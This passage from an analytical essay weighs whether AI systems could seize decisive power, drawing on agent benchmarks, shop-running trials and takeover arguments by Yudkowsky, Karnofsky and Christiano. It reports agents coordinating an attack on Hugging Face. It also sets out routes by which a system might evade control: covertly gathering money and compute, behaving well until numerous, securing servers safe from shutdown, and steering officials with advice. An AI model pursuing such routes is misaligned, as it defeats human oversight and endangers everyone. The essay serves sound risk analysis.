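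Models did much worse where success depended on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The people who set METR's original time estimates had little background on each task, like new employees. Someone already familiar with a project might finish much faster. The original tasks also had clear instructions and answers that a program could check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tasks make models look more capable than they are in ordinary work. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on real work, and says that OpenAI's horizon at 80% reliability grew far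 more slowly from June to October 2026 than the usual projections implied.

Another test supports this caution. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes GDPx, a set of realistic professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, each with an eight-hour limit. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores, including those of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

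Part of the difficulty with long tasks is that mistakes add up. If a plan has 200 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of completing them all without an error is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

if the errors are independent. But a system that notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any harm would succeed about 82% of the time. An ability to recover can therefore make a long plan practical even when the system still makes mistakes regularly.

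### Running a shop

Business simulations test whether a model can stay consistent over many simple decisions. In 2025 Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it reached $844. But the model's worst run ended with less than $500. Models sometimes forgot orders or assumed that goods had arrived when they had not, and some never recovered.

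Newer models have earned considerably more in later versions. But one person's attempt is a poor measure of what people can do, and a simulation may leave out customers who try to take advantage of the shopkeeper.

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It could find suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Anthropic reported better results after switching to newer models and giving them better tools. But when a version of the system ran a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock.

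These trials had no human shopkeeper working under the same conditions, so they cannot show how far the models were from human ability. They show that a model can be easy to influence, which the persuasion experiments did not test because participants were not trying to change the AI's goals. A model that argues very well but gives in to clever requests would be a liability in political negotiations.

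### Doing research without the right answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether models could carry out a long project without a program to check the result. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in tables of data.

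The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of computing to run the model, and further credit for experiments. For each original paper, one author then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The agents were therefore compared with researchers who had spent months on the same question.

The agents completed all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing computers and wrote up their results. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected errors the agents could not resolve. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors' own, then abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

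The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later identified, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents gave serious and minor objections similar weight, and usually added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

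Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But they studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Newer models may do better, though METR's November results suggest that judgement remained a weakness.

This weakness matters for strategy because revising a plan depends on recognising which setbacks are fatal. In mathematics, a failed proof means the model has to try something else. But a failed experiment may mean that the idea was wrong, the test was too small or the code had a bug. A general whose attack has stalled must similarly decide whether to send reinforcements or try another route.

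### One incident involving many agents

In July 2026, during a security test, many OpenAI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents can therefore coordinate against a real organisation even when their developer has not intended it.

One incident cannot show how often this would happen, since estimating a rate would require knowing how many comparable tests ended without an attack. It also does not show that the agents coordinated better than people, because no human team attempted the same thing under the same conditions. The attack ended within days, so it is only weak evidence about whether agents could sustain a campaign for years against opponents who had time to learn from it.

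## Whether better strategy would be enough to dominate the world

A successful attack on one company falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom used this term in *Superintelligence* for technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination. Christiano describes it as "overwhelming hard power" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*.

The advantage of better strategy depends on what everyone else has, so a lead in one technology may not be enough to dominate the world. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe or building its own bomb, partly because American bombs were few at first and the Soviet army was very large.

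An AI system could also have such an advantage without wanting to use it. The arguments here are about whether AI systems could take over, not whether they would try.

### From a channel of influence to control

Number 2 on Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster is about a system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and a modest channel of influence. He claims that such a system would not find it difficult to gain overpowering capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. The argument has these steps:

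1. The system is much better than people at planning, research and persuasion.
2. It can affect the world through some channel, such as an internet connection.
3. Through this channel it can get money, computing power and people's help.
4. With these it can build machines that supply everything it needs without people.
5. It can do this before people notice and stop it.
6. It can then overpower them.

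In Yudkowsky's example, the system orders custom proteins by email and persuades or bribes someone who doesn't know what they are for to mix them. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds the machines needed for the later steps. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superior mind could do, so showing that the plan would fail does not refute him, since a better strategist might find another. But this also makes his claim hard to test, because nobody can list the plans that people have not thought of.

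Bostrom's version relies more on self-improvement. As Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarises it in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), the system researches how to build better AI and in doing so gains extraordinary abilities in other areas. It can then hack computers, manipulate people, make money and design weapons, while avoiding any takeover attempt that people might detect.

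Most of the eight respondents in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* accepted number 2. One added that the system could use human institutions and infrastructure for its own ends, so step 4 may not be necessary. Another agreed but thought the claim depended heavily on the words "sufficiently high". This is a serious qualification, because if "sufficiently high" means "high enough to succeed", the claim is true by definition and the dispute is about how much ability success would take.

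A third respondent mostly agreed, depending on the channel and how carefully people monitored the system. This respondent thought a text-only channel would probably be enough for a takeover if many people tended to defer to the system's advice and nobody was being very careful, but doubted the kind of takeover Yudkowsky had in mind.

A system that only gives advice could have considerable power without controlling any machine. Suppose a finance minister, a general and the head of a power company all consult the same system. It could learn what each is planning and give each of them advice that seems sensible on its own but serves the system's plan when all three follow it. This would work only as long as they did not compare the advice they received or ask someone else.

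### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the first steps of the takeover argument. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that it is different from intelligence. Human brains have changed little in thousands of years, but technology has made people much more powerful, so that they can build things, such as railways, that even a Stone Age genius could not have built.

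This is a good argument against assuming that a brilliant mind is automatically powerful. It is less reassuring about a system trained on human writing, which would start with much of the knowledge that made people powerful. The system would still lack factories, legal authority and most people's trust.

In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI are external, so an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising it. In a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kapoor also argued that even capable systems gain real-world power only through the choices of people and institutions.

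But people can make those choices quickly, and sometimes carelessly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. The figures may differ because the researchers counted different things, and neither measures how often doctors follow advice they disagree with. A doctor in the AI Futures Project describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking the AI whether it has any problems, which involves less reliance on the AI than deferring to it would.

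Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in some skills. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason is "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that nobody can predict.

For forecasts, this limit depends on the available information. If I is the information and p(I) is the true probability of an event given that information, the best possible average Brier score is

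E[ p(I) · (1 − p(I)) ]

In an even race between two candidates, a poll that moves one candidate's chance to 80% or 20% lowers the best possible score from 0.25 to 0.16. A more accurate poll that moves the chance to 95% or 5% lowers it to about 0.05. No amount of intelligence can beat these limits without more information, but a strategist with better sources has a better limit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the limit moves as data improves, but maintain that expert teams with simple tools can get nearly everything out of the available data.

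AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit of forecasting ability should be at the human level. It points out that anyone guessing the limit would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability includes the tools humans use, among them AI, so progress in AI can improve human forecasting as well as AI forecasting.

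Chess shows the problem with this reply. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a person working with a program could beat the program alone. Eventually the programs became so strong that the person added almost nothing. If a person who only passes on a program's moves still counts as a skilled human with a tool, no result could show that AI is better. The risk of takeover depends on whether the tool can be relied on to work for the person using it.

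The evidence from 2026 on Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions is mixed. AI systems have matched the best human forecasters without clearly passing them, so the forecasting prediction has held so far, but the gap closed quickly, which counts against any idea that machines would stop well short of experts. The persuasion results look worse for Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI clearly outdid skilled persuaders in short conversations. But the effects mostly faded, and the experiments did not ask people to do anything seriously against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, calls both predictions falsified or soon to be, which is premature in both cases.

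In mid-2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten called forecasting "a great test case". He argued that if AI levels off near the best human forecasters, the human level may be special in some way, and that if AI goes far beyond them, people should expect the same in other skills. He expected a decisive answer within two years.

*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) disputes the use of forecasting as the test. Its author had helped to compare prediction markets with simpler methods on American football, baseball and box office revenue, and found that polls and basic statistical models did almost as well. The author expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting, because most events people want to forecast are about as unpredictable as next month's weather, but wildly better at most other things. The logic seems right. If forecasts can't get much better,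 that would limit one part of strategy, for the AI and its opponents alike, but it would reveal little about designing weapons or finding flaws in software, where chance matters less and success is easy to recognise.

### Limits that reading does not remove

Weather is a chaotic system, in which small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. If errors double every d days, a forecast remains useful for about

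T = d · log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

If errors double every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Parts of politics may behave similarly, because a chance meeting or a misread order can change the course of a war. A plan that depends on predicting such events years ahead will fail even if a superhuman strategist makes it.

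A good strategist can avoid plans of this kind and adjust to events it could not predict. Small advantages also add up over many contests. A player who wins each round 55% of the time has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds. Chaos therefore slows a superior strategist but does not stop it, as long as it can survive its losses. If people shut down an AI system after its first failed attempt, its advantage would not have time to add up.

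Secrets are a harder limit for a system that can only read. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were probably working on a bomb in secret and warned Stalin. But the design that Soviet scientists copied for their first bomb came from spies. An AI system that could hack computers or recruit informants could also obtain secrets, so secrecy would mostly slow it down and make it risk discovery.

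No strategist can predict a random choice before it is made. Suppose inspectors roll dice each month to choose one in ten data centres to visit. An AI system hiding in one of these centres would have a 28% chance of avoiding a visit for a year and an 8% chance of avoiding one for two years. Splitting up among several centres would make a visit to at least one of them more likely. This defence works against any level of intelligence, provided the inspectors recognise what they find and nobody corrupts them.

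Experiments also take time. If a share s of a project's time goes on unavoidable waiting, and a system does everything else k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If k is 100, a ten-year project that includes three years of waiting would still take just over three years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are hard limits on how fast anyone can learn about people and organisations, because societies will not allow rapid experiments on them. Their example is the self-driving car, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous, while AlphaZero learned its games in hours.

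AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the limit depends on how much a learner gets from each experience. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about evidence in general. A single yes-or-no result can at best rule out half of the possibilities, so 20 well-chosen results could narrow a million equally likely explanations down to one. A better scientist would therefore need fewer experiments, but couldn't shorten one that has to run for a fixed time, such as a vaccine trial that follows people for a year.

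A system also could not practise taking over the world. Yudkowsky himself remarks that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at an act that large, because people would notice. The system would have to combine skills it had learned on other tasks and rely on them carrying over to a situation it had never faced. The weak judgement that AI agents have shown in open-ended research would be a serious handicap.

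Dependence on industry may be the strongest physical limit. AI systems run on chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Those machines need parts from many other firms, electricity, and skilled technicians. A system that destroyed this economy before replacing it would soon stop working.

Replacing it could take a long time. Increasing a robot workforce from one million to one billion takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if it doubles annually and less than a year if monthly. AI Futures Project accepts that robots and factories are a greater barrier than office work but does not consider them insurmountable, especially with AI helping to design factories and deal with regulators. Christiano thinks the gap between AI that only does research and AI that controls robots everywhere is probably less than a year.

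A system could also have great power while still depending on people, as every dictator does. It could hire workers through ordinary companies, where most employees never meet the owners. This dependence would let people resist, but only if they knew they were working for the system and agreed to stop. So the need for factories and energy limits the order in which a system could act, and is a bigger obstacle to a sudden break with humanity than to a gradual rise to power.

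### Governments and rival AI systems

Delay gives opponents time to act. Christiano argues that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how difficult a covert takeover would be and how strongly and effectively governments would respond. He was writing about an AI company that used its own system to seize power, but a system acting alone would face many of the same obstacles. It would have to acquire computing power, money and weapons without alarming states that already have armies and intelligence services.

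Christiano also doubts that one system would be far ahead of everything else. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which works against systems that hide their abilities, so he expects people to see somewhat weaker versions of a dangerous ability before the strongest one. He thinks that by the time an AI system could overpower humanity with the kind of technology Yudkowsky imagines, other AI systems will have either killed people "in more boring ways" or greatly advanced human research.

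The second possibility shows how limited his disagreement is. Christiano thinks that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps through an abrupt "coup" that leaves little opportunity to resist. If incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm, he sees very little chance that people would keep meaningful control of their future. He is also not confident that governments would respond adequately. In 2019 he put the odds that they would at 50–50, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

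These views are consistent because a strategic advantage depends on the opposition. A single system that is somewhat better at strategy than people would face governments, companies and the AI systems helping them, and it might lose even if it planned better than any one of them. The defenders would be worse off if most capable AI systems were unaligned, because they would depend on the same kind of system they were trying to resist. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about keeping control through measures such as monitoring, audits and strict limits on what each system can access. AI Futures Project considers these measures useful while AI is close to human ability but doubts they would hold against far more capable AI.

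### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being better than people at strategy. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running one copy, so its owner could run a huge number of copies on the machines used to train it.

His figures adapt a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assume that the system arrives around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of

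10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year. This workforce would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the American armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and could research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

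The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be about 30 million of them. That would still be a very large organisation, so the argument does not depend on the exact figure.

Running many copies of a model helps most when only one needs to succeed. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way into a well-defended computer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50,000 copies gets in is about 99%. But copies of one model may all overlook the same thing, and a trick that defeats one may defeat them all, as Pelrine's tactic did against a superhuman Go program. Three hundred million copies would not have the variety of experience that 300 million people do, and they could not make a year-long experiment finish sooner.

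Speed is another advantage that does not require deeper understanding. A system that worked ten times as fast as a human staff could do ten weeks of planning in the week a government spends deciding how to respond.

The obvious defence is to switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects the AI systems to behave well most of the time while their numbers grow, just as people planning a revolution avoid hopeless early attacks. The systems would look for a "headquarters", property where they could operate without the risk of being shut down. They might get people to rent it for them through persuasion, payment or threats, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do their assigned work.

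The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows how much allies can contribute. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, who were not obviously better strategists than the Aztecs. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other rival states joined him for their own reasons, and smallpox killed many of the defenders before the Aztec capital fell in 1521. An AI system might similarly exploit conflicts between countries that each hoped to benefit from its help.

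Karnofsky also considers whether a balance of power would protect people, since many companies and governments would have AI. He thinks it would not if the AI systems had different goals from people and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of the AI systems compared with that of humanity. The most doubtful part of his argument is that the systems would cooperate, which he assumes for the sake of argument. Systems from rival companies might have different goals or inform on one another. Copies of a single model seem more likely to cooperate, and OpenAI's agents did work together against Hugging Face.

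Karnofsky argues that keeping the number of AI systems small would not remove the danger. One system that escaped could hack or rent enough computers to run a few copies of itself, then use the copies to earn money and rent more computers. With fewer AI systems around, it would also face less competition for servers.

In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky defended the same view, that AI systems might take over even if they were no smarter than people. If he is right, domination does not require superhuman strategy, and even a proof that text cannot teach a system to surpass the people who wrote it would not rule out a takeover. An imitation ceiling would limit how good each copy could be, but not how many copies there were or how fast they worked.

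A ceiling below the level of a skilled person would be more reassuring. Karnofsky's copies can do any remote work that a skilled person can, including judging whether a plan is failing and keeping allies' trust for years. If training left every copy poor at these things, additional copies would make the same mistakes. But a ceiling on text prediction alone would not guarantee that weakness, because developers can add other kinds of training.
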